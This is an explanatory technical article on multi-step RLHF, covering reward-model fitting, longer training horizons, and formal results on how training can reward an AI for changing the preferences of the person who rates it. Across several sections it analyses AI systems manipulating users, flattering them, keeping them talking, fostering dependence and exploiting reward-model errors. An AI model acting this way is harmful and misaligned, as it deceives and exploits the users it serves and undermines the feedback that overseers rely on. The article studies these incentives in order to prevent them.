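# Multi-step RLHF for language models: longer reward horizons and the need to tell users apart

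## How RLHF is usually set up as a one-step problem

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output, for tasks where nobody can write down a formula for a good result. Developers use it as one stage in turning a large language model, which by itself only continues text, into an assistant such as ChatGPT. RLHF usually trains the model to get the best possible rating for its next reply. Multi-step RLHF trains it to get good ratings over several replies, with the user's messages in between. This adds little more than a summation sign to the formulas, but it can reverse which reply the training favours.

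### From comparisons to a trained model

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides the pipeline into three steps. Developers first fine-tune a model to answer questions, using examples of questions with good answers. Next, a human labeller compares two of the model's replies to the same prompt and picks the better one, and the developers fit a reward model to many such choices. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to make the language model more likely to write replies that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) established this approach, with about 10,000 examples for the first step, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

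A comparison gives only an order, and reinforcement learning needs a number. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of pairwise choice from 1952. It assumes that every reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a labeller preferring $y$ to $y'$ depends on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

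When two replies have equal scores, the labeller is equally likely to choose either. The labeller picks the higher-scored reply about 73% of the time when it leads by one point, and about 88% of the time when it leads by two. The reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Its training minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ over all the comparisons, where $y_c$ is the reply the labeller chose and $y_r$ is the one the labeller rejected. This is equivalent to maximising the probability of the observed choices.

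The language model now plays the part of the policy, the rule that selects an action in each situation. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, give the standard objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\, r(x,y) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is a set of prompts and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before this stage. The KL divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities over replies have moved from the old model's, and $\beta$ controls how strongly that change is penalized. The penalty is used because the reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy trained to maximize the score without it will find text that scores well by exploiting the reward model's errors.

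### One action or many

In this objective, the model sees a prompt, writes a reply and receives a score, and the episode ends. Reinforcement learning researchers call such problems contextual bandits, after the slot machine, where each pull gives one payout and has no effect on which machine comes next. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) write single-turn RLHF as a decision process with a horizon of one, where the horizon is the number of timesteps over which training adds up reward. Lambert describes the setup as having no state transitions, since each prompt comes from a dataset and the model's reply has no influence on the next one.

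The prompt can be a long conversation. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes single-turn training in which the policy writes one response to a conversation history from the dataset and the reward model scores it. Labellers sometimes compare replies at every turn of a chat, and the chat then continues from the reply they chose. According to Lambert, developers can later unroll such a chat into many separate training prompts. So a model can train on a lot of multi-turn data without any of its own replies affecting a later turn.

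The one-step setup is still the default in published work. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) calls single-turn reinforcement learning a "widely adopted paradigm" in RLHF. Lambert's September 2026 edition describes the horizon as "often single-step", but allows that a conversation can be modeled as something longer. It is harder to establish what the largest companies do because, as Lambert also notes, the developers of the most complex models have not released the full details of their training.

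The same training becomes a many-step problem if the definition of an action changes. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) treat that definition as flexible in *Improving Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models*. The problem is a bandit when the action is a whole reply, but the horizon is generally longer than one step when the action is a token (a word or part of one) or a step of reasoning. With tokens, the horizon can run into the thousands. Proximal policy optimisation, the algorithm behind much early RLHF, commonly treats each token as an action and uses a second network to estimate the remaining reward at each token.

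But token-level training accounts for consequences only up to the end of the reply. Each next state is the old text plus whatever the model has just added, so nothing from the user or anyone else enters along the way. The reward is still given to the reply as a whole. Chen and colleagues object to this because a single number can't show which sentences contributed to it. This is a real problem, but it is separate from the problem of accounting for later turns.

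Here, "multi-step" means that each timestep is one reply from the model. After each reply, the user writes a response that the model does not control but must then answer. In the formulation of Lang and colleagues, the state is the dialogue so far, the action is the model's reply, and the next state is the dialogue with that reply and the user's response added. The user is therefore part of the environment.

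### The two objectives

Let $x_t$ be the conversation before reply $t$, $y_t$ the reply, and $u_t$ the user's next message, so that $x_{t+1} = (x_t, y_t, u_t)$. Leaving out the KL penalty, which belongs in both, the two objectives are

$$\underbrace{\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(x_0,y_0)\,\big]}_{\text{myopic}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^{t}\, r(x_t,y_t)\Big]}_{\text{cumulative}}$$

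$H$ is the horizon. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a rating five turns away counts about 59% as much as an immediate one. The objective on the right reduces to the one on the left when $H = 1$ or $\gamma = 0$.

Lambert reports that virtually all RLHF implementations set the discount factor $\gamma$ to 1. This discount applies between the tokens of a single reply, so a value of 1 doesn't give full weight to later replies, because the calculation doesn't include any.

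The two objectives can lead to different responses, as in this example with invented ratings. A user asks which tax form to file without naming a country. The model can guess the country and answer immediately, or it can ask for it.

| Reply now | Rating now | Rating next turn | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Ask a clarifying question | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

In myopic training, answering at once earns a reward of 0.6 and asking earns 0.3, so the model learns to answer at once. Over a horizon of two turns with no discount, answering at once earns 0.8 in total and asking earns 1.2, so the model learns to ask. Asking still earns more with discounting unless the discount is severe, with $\gamma$ at or below 3/7 (about 0.43).

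One might reply that a thoughtful labeller would see the better outcome coming and give the question the higher rating in the first place. If so, myopic training would get this case right. In general, if the score of a reply already included everything that was going to follow from it, a horizon of one would lose nothing. Reinforcement learning calls that quantity the Q-value: the total reward expected from taking an action now and following a given policy afterwards. Liu and colleagues show where it enters. With the KL penalty included, the best one-step policy satisfies

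$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \frac{1}{\beta}\big(r(x,y) - V(x)\big)$$

where $V(x)$ depends only on the prompt. For longer horizons the formula keeps its shape and the Q-value takes the place of $r$. (They derive this for steps of reasoning, where the next state is certain. With a person in the loop, the Q-value also has to average over what that person might write.)

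Much therefore depends on whether people's ratings of single replies approximate Q-values. Lang and colleagues doubt that they do. They argue that a rater can hardly tell whether answering or asking a question is better without seeing how the user reacts to the question and what the model then does with the reaction. Zhang (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, provides a little experimental support. Zhang suspects that models fail to ask because labellers judge replies only against what came before. Labels based on simulated later turns improved F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, by 5% over standard labels on questions with several possible readings. This modest gain on question-answering datasets is consistent with Zhang's suspicion but doesn't establish that labelling practice is the cause.

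A longer horizon does not automatically benefit the user, either. In another example from Lang and colleagues, a seller's opening price looks like a mistake when judged alone but makes sense as part of a plan to sell for more. The sum also counts a high later rating in full, whether the person got better help or the earlier replies changed how the person judges.

Adding up scores across turns uses the reward model in a way it was not trained for. The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on differences between scores, and the labeller always compares replies to the same prompt. Adding any quantity $c(x)$ that depends only on the conversation so far would therefore leave every predicted choice unchanged, so single-turn comparisons cannot determine $c(x)$. One-step training is unaffected, since $c(x)$ is equal for all the candidate replies. In the cumulative objective, however, the first reply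 helps to determine $x_1$, so $c(x_1)$ no longer cancels, and the policy can increase its total score by steering towards conversations in which the reward model happens to give every reply a high score.

The scores of the replies in a conversation can be combined by taking their mean or their undiscounted sum. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* uses the mean for its multi-turn runs. The two methods rank policies identically if every conversation has the same number of turns. If the length can vary and scores are positive, the sum, unlike the mean, rewards a policy for keeping the user talking.

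### Why one step remains the default

Much RLHF training is one-step partly because of the data available. One-step training can use archived conversations with real people, but multi-step training needs someone to answer the model's new replies during training. That role often goes to a simulated user, a language model that plays the person. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* notes that such simulators keep at most a real user's first message and generate the rest. In its experiments, multi-turn training alone was not enough to beat the single-turn baseline. Only training with a sufficiently human-like simulator consistently matched or improved on that baseline.

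Multi-turn data is also hard to collect from real people. Lambert remarks that collection is hardly practical if the people who write the prompts cannot also label the replies, since the conversation has to continue in real time. Another difficulty is credit assignment, which means working out which action earned the reward. *EIBench* (2026), a benchmark for conversations about emotions, notes that a single score at the end of an interaction cannot show which turn helped and which one hurt.

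### Agents that train on checked tasks

Some language model training in 2026 does run over many steps. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a term that Lambert dates to the autumn of 2024, replaces the reward model with an automatic check, for instance of a mathematical answer or a piece of code. It has since spread to agents that call tools and act over many steps, and Lambert describes rapid growth in the computing power that developers use for it. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) formally classes preference-based fine-tuning as a "degenerate" decision process and agent training as a process of many steps in which the model observes only part of its surroundings.

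Multi-step RLHF differs from that work in where the reward comes from, though both can involve many steps and a user. In *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026), the agent can send messages to a user as well as call tools, but a verifier checks whether the final state of the environment, or the full record of what the agent did, meets the instructions. An agent that books the wrong flight fails this check even if it has charmed the customer. Multi-step RLHF has no such outcome to check, and the reward at each turn is a human judgement or a model's imitation of one. If the labeller is also the user, the earlier replies may already have influenced that judgement.

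Some projects fall into both categories. *From Correctness to Preference* (2026) trains agents on two rewards, one for completing the task correctly and coherently and one for how well the agent's conduct suits a particular user. The second reward raises all the problems of RLHF, regardless of the first.

### Whose judgement the reward model holds

The function $r(x,y)$ takes a conversation and a reply as inputs, but not the identity of the person judging. It is fitted to comparisons from many labellers, who for the most popular models come mainly from professional workforces, as Lambert reports. If one labeller welcomes clarifying questions and another finds them irritating, fitting a single reward to both sets of choices produces a compromise that may describe neither person. Lambert sees a conflict between reinforcement learning, which was developed around clearly defined goals, and a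 procedure that reduces many people's desires to one function. He also leaves open whether the labeller should be the person who wrote the prompt. Using a different person guards against sycophancy, the habit of flattering users or agreeing with them, but it also means that the score is a stranger's opinion of what the user received. With a horizon of one reply, the reward only has to reflect how people judge that reply on average. Over a whole conversation, the model is dealing with one particular person, whose reaction at the third turn depends on what they made of the first two, and a reward model without the user's identity as an input can't track that person's reactions across turns.

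## Formal analysis: what a longer horizon rewards

Training on single replies loses nothing if each score already includes what the reply leads to. Whether it does depends on what labellers have in mind when they choose between two replies. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, argue that the usual account of these choices is wrong and that ordinary RLHF may take more account of later consequences than its formula implies. They assume the labeller's standards are fixed. If a conversation can change those standards, a model trained over a long horizon can also raise its reward by changing them.

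### Judging outcomes or judging decisions

The Bradley-Terry model relates a labeller's choice to the difference between two scores, but it does not specify what the scores measure. Most work on learning from preferences assumes that they measure outcomes, so the labeller adds up the reward earned within each of two pieces of behaviour and tends to prefer the one with the larger total. Knox and colleagues instead favour the assumption that the labeller judges how good the decisions were compared with the best ones available. The difference matters when luck or later consequences are involved. For example, a labeller judging outcomes prefers buying a winning lottery ticket to buying a losing one, but may consider both purchases mistakes if judging decisions.

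Reinforcement learning has a standard measure of how good a decision is. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the Q-value of action $a$ in state $s$ when the best possible policy follows, and let $V^*(s)$ be the total reward expected from following that policy from $s$ onwards. The optimal advantage is

$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

The best action has an advantage of 0, and any worse action has a negative advantage whose size is the reward it gives up. In the earlier tax-form example, asking for the country led to a total reward of 1.2 and answering at once led to 0.8. If those are the best totals available after each reply, asking has an advantage of 0 and answering at once has −0.4. A labeller who judges decisions therefore tends to pick the question, even though its immediate rating is lower.

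Knox and colleagues apply this to the published methods behind ChatGPT, Meta's Llama 2 and DeepMind's Sparrow. These methods treat a conversation as a bandit problem, which amounts to setting the discount factor to 0, an odd choice for systems that hold many-turn conversations. The comparison data can't justify this choice, because when each comparison covers a single reply, fitting gives the same function whatever the discount factor, even though the best behaviour often depends on the discount factor.

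If labellers judge decisions, the same training procedure is not short-sighted. The fitted function then approximates $A^*$, and always picking the reply with the highest advantage is the best policy for the whole conversation. The discount factor no longer matters, because under $A^*$ the best action in every state scores exactly 0 and no continuation can add more than 0. Planning further ahead therefore can't improve on the best immediate score.

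This also bears on $c(x)$, the general level of the scores in a given conversation, which single-turn comparisons cannot determine. If the scores are advantages, the best available reply should score 0, but the fitting does not enforce this. When Knox and colleagues shifted the learned scores to meet this condition in 90 small grid worlds, maximizing the sum of the scores over many steps led to the same behaviour as taking the best immediate score. Without the shift, the long-horizon policies could seek or avoid the end of the task whether or not the real task called for it. If some loop of moves had a positive total, a policy could collect unlimited reward by never finishing. If every loop had a negative total, the best policy was to finish.

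A conversation never returns to exactly the same state, but summing positive scores creates the same kind of error by giving the model an incentive to keep the user talking. So if labellers already judge decisions, summing their scores across turns adds a source of error without adding foresight.

Knox and colleagues cite their own earlier study, in which the decision account fitted human choices better than the outcome account did. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, latest version April 2026) tested whether people could be steered towards one way of judging. Subjects compared pairs of short vehicle routes on a grid. Each move subtracted one point, a coin added one and reaching the destination added 50.

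The researchers tried three methods. They showed groups of about 40 people a statistic next to each route, either the reward earned or the shortfall from the best decisions, and this moved choices significantly towards the displayed statistic. Teaching groups of ten people to calculate one of the statistics also worked when they then judged routes in the same game. Only the training in outcomes carried over to a new game. The researchers suspect that the harder calculation tired people out. They also report that untrained subjects in this experiment already fitted the decision account better than the outcome-trained subjects fitted the outcome account, which left less room for decision training to improve the fit.

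Changing the question had weaker effects, in groups of nine or ten people. Compared with "Which path do you prefer?", "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" produced a small but significant shift towards judging outcomes. "Which path reflects better decision-making?" produced a shift small enough to be chance. In a version of the game with random teleports, one question was meant to make people judge a route's expected result, but the only significant shift it produced was towards judging decisions. The interventions usually improved the learned reward functions. One exception was training people to judge outcomes, which made the reward functions worse when people judged routes in the game they had trained on, but better in the new game.

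This is decent evidence that people tend to judge decisions and that instructions can change how they judge, but only for a game whose rules the subjects had just learned. In a chat, labellers would have to foresee the later turns, which Lang and colleagues doubt they can do. The optimal advantage also assumes perfect replies from then on, whereas a clarifying question helps only if the actual model uses the answer well. So on the advantage reading, one-step RLHF could be far-sighted, but this doesn't establish that any particular model is.

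### When the judge can change

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop the assumption that the person's standards stay fixed. They define a Dynamic Reward MDP (DR-MDP), an extension of the usual decision process, with five parts:

- a set of states $\mathcal{S}$, such as the possible conversations so far;
- a set of cognitive states $\Theta$;
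- a set of actions $\mathcal{A}$, such as the model's possible replies;
- a transition rule $\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$, which gives the chances of the next state and the next cognitive state;
- a reward function $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ for each $\theta$ in $\Theta$.

A cognitive state $\theta$ covers everything about a person that affects how they judge the system, including preferences, beliefs and mood. The transition rule includes the system's action, so the system's behaviour can change $\theta$. Each reward function also covers situations the person is not in, so it can represent someone's objection today to a future in which they are happily misled.

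One could instead make $\theta$ part of the state and go back to an ordinary decision process with one reward function. That would not settle which version of the person should judge each step. The obvious way of doing it lets the current $\theta$ judge, and Carroll and colleagues treat this as one possible objective among several. Four of their objectives correspond roughly to ways of doing RLHF:

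| Objective | Quantity to maximise | Nearest form of RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$ | The user rates every turn and training adds up the ratings |
| Final reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_H}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$ | Someone rates the finished conversation |
| Initial reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$ | Developers fit a reward model beforehand, then train over many turns |
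| Myopic reward | $R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$ | Training counts only the next reply |

The match is loose and needs several assumptions, including that the reward model can identify the person's cognitive state from its input. It also depends on the choice of timestep. Carroll and colleagues list standard RLHF for language models under both final and myopic reward. Both fit because a labeller judges a reply after reading all of it. If each token is a timestep, the reward comes at the end of the sequence, and if each whole reply is a timestep, the horizon is one step. When the labeller is not the user, the direct incentive is to influence the labeller.

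### The same person under four objectives

In an appendix, Carroll and colleagues give a small example that clearly separates the objectives. A person can be in an original state or an influenced state. At each step, the system either influences the person, which puts them in the influenced state for the next step, or does nothing, which returns them to the original state. In each state, the person rates the two actions as follows.

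| Who is judging | Do nothing | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| The original state | 5 | 0 |
| The influenced state | 25 | 20 |

In both states of mind, the person prefers by five points that the system do nothing, but in the influenced state they rate every action 20 points higher. If the person starts in the original state and the horizon is ten steps, never influencing earns $10 \times 5 = 50$ in real-time reward. The best real-time policy influences at once for a reward of 0, continues for eight more steps at 20 each, and does nothing on the last step for 25, which totals $0 + 8 \times 20 + 25 = 185$. This is more than three times what never influencing earns, even though on nine of the ten steps the policy takes the action the person likes less in either state of mind.

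Final reward changes when the best policy influences the person. The whole sequence is scored according to the person's state after the last action, so the best policy does nothing for nine steps and then influences the person once. The influenced person gives the first nine steps 25 points each and the last step 20, for a total of 245. Rating a finished conversation can therefore reward a single late change in the person who rates it. Initial reward and myopic reward both favour never influencing the person in this example, which may make them look safe.

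A second example shows their weaknesses. A system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. In his original state, he rates the conspiracy theories at −100 and being left alone at 10. After seeing them once, he becomes a believer and rates more of them at 100 and being left alone at −100. One step without them returns him to his original state.

Myopic training leaves the original Bob alone, because he rates that 10 and conversion −100, but it keeps feeding conspiracy theories to a Bob who already believes them. Final reward favours converting him even at a horizon of one, because the believer rates the conversion 100, while an unconverted Bob would rate being left alone only 10. Under initial reward, the best policy depends on which Bob the developers asked. If the reward model reflects the believer's judgements, the best policy keeps him a believer and converts him back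 whenever he drifts away. Retraining the reward model periodically may not help, since the believer can repeat that he wants more conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

Maximising initial reward can still change a person's standards as a side effect, even though it gives no credit for changing them. In another of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. Maximising reward by his initial standards means encouraging him to become a poet, which changes his standards so that he rates each further step at −10. A stronger dislike would make the outcome worse in real-time reward, without limit.

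This case matters for multi-step RLHF because one plausible approach is to fit a reward model first and then train over simulated conversations. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot whose reward model reflects a user's preferences at a time when he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. Long-horizon training on that model could teach the chatbot to encourage those patterns, even if he would later have questioned them. Freezing the reward model removes the direct gain from making the user easier to please, but it also leaves out anything the user learns.

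### Three effects of a longer horizon

Earlier researchers disagreed about whether a longer horizon encourages influence, and Carroll and colleagues show how all of them could be right. Some recommended short horizons to protect against it, some gave examples of influence with a horizon of one, and one suggested that a longer horizon can remove certain kinds of influence.

By their definition, a policy influences the person if the sequence $\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1}$ has different probabilities under it than under an inaction policy, which always does nothing. An objective has an influence incentive if every optimal policy for it influences the person. The definition includes good influence, such as teaching, and unplanned side effects. It does not require that the system represent the person's mind or aim to change it.

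A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If it takes eight turns to win someone's trust and exploit it, training over five turns never includes a complete attempt, so it cannot reward one. Every strategy that fits into five turns also fits into eight, so a longer horizon only adds strategies. Teaching someone a difficult idea can take as many turns, so a short horizon rules out good influence too.

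A longer horizon also gives the gains from influencing a user more time to exceed the initial loss. Converting Bob takes one step, which yields 110 points less than leaving him alone. Each later step then yields 100 points instead of 10, a gain of 90. Over two steps, conversion yields 0 in total and leaving him alone yields 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30, so conversion gives the higher real-time reward from the third step onwards. Discounting, like a shorter horizon, favours leaving him alone. Even with no limit on the number of steps, conversion yields more only if the discount factor is above 0.55.

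The remaining effect works the other way, because a longer horizon can include the later drop in reward that influence causes. Suppose a recommender system can show a user ordinary news or clickbait. Clickbait gets a higher reward now but leaves the user disillusioned, which lowers the reward afterwards. With a horizon of one step, the best choice is clickbait. With a longer horizon, the best policy shows ordinary news until the last step and then switches to clickbait, because the drop in reward would come after the horizon ends. If there is no last step and the system always plans at least two steps ahead, it keeps showing news. For a chatbot, a horizon of one conversation can still leave an incentive to end the conversation with something the user will regret the next day.

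The effects can also combine. In another appendix example, doing nothing earns 1 point per step. An influencing policy earns −10 on each of the first two steps, then 9 on the third and one point less on each step after that. Influence isn't possible at a horizon of one. At horizons of two to five it earns less than doing nothing, from six to 15 it earns more, and from 16 onward it earns less again. A developer who tested horizons of three and 20 would find no incentive at either and could wrongly conclude that there was none in between. Carroll and colleagues also construct a case in which the incentive appears and disappears forever as the horizon alternates between odd and even, though they don't expect such cases in practice.

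When several kinds of influence are possible, each can have its own thresholds. Lengthening a recommender system's horizon might remove clickbait but also make it worthwhile to encourage compulsive use. The safest horizon therefore depends on which kinds of influence are available, how soon they increase reward, and whether the person's later ratings ever reflect the harm.

### When influence must eventually win

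Theorem 1 of Carroll and colleagues gives conditions under which a long enough horizon always favours influence under real-time reward. The process is deterministic, with finitely many states and actions, and the person has two possible reward functions, an original one and an influenced one. The person starts with the original and switches to the influenced one only if the system takes a particular influence action in a state it can reach. The change is permanent.

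Let $\bar r_{\text{orig}}$ be the highest average reward per step that any policy can earn in the long run without ever influencing the person. Let $\bar r_{\text{infl}}$ be the long-run average that some policy earns once the influence has happened, as judged by the influenced person. The theorem states that if

$$\bar r_{\text{infl}} - \bar r_{\text{orig}} > \epsilon$$

for some positive $\epsilon$, then there is a horizon beyond which every optimal policy influences the person.

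The proof compares a one-time loss of reward with a gain that grows with the horizon. It uses a policy that takes the shortest route to the state where influence is possible, influences the person, and then follows the policy with the higher average. Getting there takes a fixed number of steps, so any reward lost on the way does not grow with the horizon. In a finite process without randomness, every fixed policy eventually enters a repeating cycle, so the long-run averages exist and the first few steps don't affect them. The influencing policy therefore beats any policy that never influences by more than $\epsilon$ per step on average, and over a long enough horizon this gain exceeds the initial loss. The published proof treats the non-influencing policies as finite in number and takes the longest of the horizons needed to beat each one. Policies that also depend on the time left do not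 change the result, because their total reward can exceed what the best average would give by at most a fixed amount.

The theorem's conditions are fairly narrow. Neither the ten-step example nor Bob's case meets them, because doing nothing reverses the change in both, yet influence still increases total reward in both. The conditions are therefore sufficient but not necessary. With real users, the higher average must also last long enough to make up for the reward lost in achieving it, which it may not if the person leaves the service or later turns against it. The theorem also concerns optimal policies, and only experiments can show whether training a real language model would find one. Finally, the theorem does not distinguish between a person who rates replies more highly because they have learned something and one who does so because of flattery.

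### Long horizons inside short-sighted training

Myopic training avoids any risks of long horizons only if the quantity being maximised is itself short-term. Carroll and colleagues give the example of YouTube's recommender system in 2016, which chose videos one at a time, each to maximise the predicted watch time of the whole session. Its target therefore depended on what the user watched afterwards.

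They argue that such a system approaches the result of long-horizon reinforcement learning if its developers keep retraining it. The developers start with a model $\hat Q(s,a)$ that predicts the long-term metric for each possible recommendation in each situation. They deploy a policy that picks the recommendation with the highest prediction, record what happens, update the model on the new records, and deploy again. Updating the model, a step called policy evaluation, estimates how well the current policy does. Choosing the highest prediction then improves the policy. Repeating these two steps is policy iteration, a standard method that converges on the best long-horizon policy if the predictions are accurate enough.

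The repetition matters because it lets foresight build up over several rounds, even though each round optimises one reply at a time. Suppose a chatbot asks clarifying questions but makes poor use of the answers. In its records, asking will lead to bad conversations, so the first round of retraining discourages it. If a later round improves how the model uses the answers, asking will lead to better conversations in the new records, and the next round will favour it. If the metric were the number of days on which users return, the same process could build up a strategy that slowly makes them dependent on the chatbot.

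Like the advantage reading, this argument implies that the horizon in a system's training formula doesn't show how far-sighted the system is. Carroll and colleagues suggest treating the longest horizon of any metric that a repeatedly retrained system optimises as its effective horizon. They also list reasons why the effect may be weaker in practice than in the proof. Long-term metrics are hard to predict well, users and content change between rounds, and real recommender systems filter and reorder results after the model has scored them. Accurate predictions also require records of actions that the current policy rarely takes. For a language model trained with RLHF, the KL penalty would further limit how far the policy can move. The proof establishes where an idealised process ends up, but how much these factors weaken the effect in real systems has yet to be measured.

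### Objectives that account for the change

Since no horizon removes every incentive to influence the person, Carroll and colleagues also examine objectives that address these incentives directly. One scores each step by the reward functions the person would have had without the system. This avoids locking in the person's first opinions, but the policy can still change the person, as in the case of Derek, who in his natural state wants to be a poet. A stricter version maximises real-time reward only over policies that leave the natural course of the person's standards unchanged. In most of their examples, this allows only the policy of doing nothing. Another option is to treat one reward function as correct, such as the one the person would have if fully informed, but somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it can still change the person.

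The paper's own proposal, ParetoUD, accepts a policy only if every reward function the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as inaction. Among the acceptable policies, it picks one that no other acceptable policy can improve on under one reward function without doing worse under another. In one example, a person called Taylor cannot decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Taylor would consider staying stuck the worst outcome whether undecided, a cook or a teacher, so the system may encourage either career. In Bob's case, the original Bob objects to any conspiracy theories, so the system has to leave him alone. Because a single reward function can rule out a policy, ParetoUD is safe for Bob but often too restrictive for a tutor or a therapist.

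### What counts as doing nothing

ParetoUD and the definition of influence both need a clear definition of inaction. A recommender system always has to show something, and Carroll and colleagues admit that treating ordinary news as the baseline in the clickbait example is somewhat arbitrary. A chatbot has the same problem. If a distressed user asks for advice, a refusal is also an action and may affect the user more than an answer. The baseline could be a world in which the user never had the chatbot, but that baseline would depend on whether they would have asked a friend, searched the web or done nothing.

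The policy that earns 185 points is optimal under real-time reward regardless of which baseline defines inaction. A different baseline can change whether that policy counts as influence, but not what the training rewards. But for ParetoUD and the objectives built on the person's natural course, the baseline is part of the objective, so a badly chosen one would change the trained behaviour.

### Whether the ratings share a scale

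Real-time reward adds up ratings given by different states of mind, which makes sense only if a point means the same to each of them. The result of 185 against 50 depends entirely on that assumption. Subtracting 20 points from both of the influenced state's ratings makes them 5 and 0, the same as the original state's. Each state still prefers doing nothing by five points, but influence no longer raises the total reward. Comparisons between replies to the same prompt cannot determine which set of ratings is correct, because the ratings' overall level is part of the undetermined quantity $c(x)$.

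A defender of real-time reward can object that if the numbers do share a scale and the converted Bob gains 100 points per step, perhaps the system should convert him. If that conclusion is unacceptable, perhaps the original Bob should have rated conversion much lower than −100, in proportion to how long it would last. Carroll and colleagues reply that the converted Bob could then raise his own ratings, and the two would keep adjusting their ratings against each other without end. They also describe an AI personal trainer that nudges a tired woman to exercise, with the same numbers as in Bob's case. Many people would approve of the nudge but disapprove of converting Bob to conspiracy theories, so the numbers alone can't determine which influence is acceptable.

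The scale also affects what training will do, because a policy trained on summed scores exploits differences in level whether or not they mean anything. Scoring each reply by its advantage would remove this opportunity. If the best option in each state of mind scores 0, the influenced state in the ten-step example no longer provides an extra 20 points, and converting the original Bob loses 110 points that later steps never recover. Advantage scoring would not remove all influence, because a believer's best option is still more conspiracy theories, and a user who prefers clickbait today would still give it the top score.

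## Formal analysis: why the reward model must be able to tell users apart

Training maximises real-time, final or initial reward depending on whose judgement the reward model has learned. Developers usually fit a reward model to the choices of many people. In an appendix, Carroll and colleagues give three conditions under which the model represents a single cognitive state rather than a blend of several.

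### Three conditions

The most important condition is that each state $s$ contains enough information to identify the cognitive state $\theta$ of the person giving feedback. "User-distinguishability" is a descriptive name for this condition, not the paper's term. The state doesn't have to include a name or an account number, because two people in the same cognitive state judge alike and the reward model doesn't need to separate them. Recognising the user isn't enough, though, because the same user may judge differently when tired or after a long conversation, and the state must also contain information about those changes. The reward model doesn't need an explicit variable for $\theta$. For example, if people who write terse messages prefer short replies, a model that takes the conversation as input can learn to score short replies higher after terse messages.

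Carroll and colleagues consider this fairly reasonable when people rate their own interactions with a system. A recommender system, for instance, can infer a user's tastes from a long history of clicks and likes, but a chatbot reading the first message of a new conversation has much less information about the user.

They also assume shared dynamics, which means that people in the same cognitive state and situation are equally likely to change in any given way. Otherwise, two users who judge alike today might react differently to flattery, and the policy would need information that tells them apart. The remaining condition is coverage, which means that the reinforcement learning has to include the situations and cognitive states the system will meet in use, and the learned reward has to be accurate for them. Collecting feedback from many people helps with coverage, but it also adds to the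 differences between users that the state has to reveal.

In principle, developers could meet these conditions by grouping people who are in the same cognitive state, fitting a reward function to each group, and using records to estimate how people move between states. Carroll and colleagues sketch this procedure but assume that someone can observe $\theta$. The closest work they cite infers $\theta$ from users' histories, but only in simulation.

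### Claim 2 and its three cases

Claim 2 of the appendix states that under these conditions the learned reward equals the reward function of some cognitive state:

$$\hat R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) = \hat R_{\theta}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

The relevant $\theta$ depends on how the developers collected the feedback. Maximising the sum of learned rewards then maximises the sum of $\hat R_\theta$, and the policy should generalise to new users much as it would if the developers had modelled $\theta$ explicitly. The argument covers three ways of collecting feedback.

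If people rate each step as it happens, the label for step $t$ comes from $\theta_t$. The state reveals $\theta_t$, so the reward model learns $R_{\theta_t}$ and training maximises real-time reward. The reward model never learns how the same person would have judged that step in another state of mind.

If we use one cognitive state to evaluate a whole conversation, we can choose the state the person ends in, $\theta_H$, or the one they start in, $\theta_0$. The same reasoning then gives final or initial reward, respectively.

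Finally, the same $\theta$ may determine the reward for every conversation, whatever happens in it and whether or not that person takes part. Training then maximises total reward by one fixed standard.

The single-labeller set-up is the simplest version of this last case. If all the feedback comes from one person with stable standards, or from people who judge alike, there is only one standard, and the reward model can learn it without working out who is judging. But one labeller can still supply two standards, for example by being strict in the morning and lenient in the afternoon, and the reward model will blend them unless the state includes the time of day or something else that separates them. If the labeller is also the user and the conversation changes them, the state again has to track $\theta$. The learned standard applies to other users only as far as they agree with the labeller.

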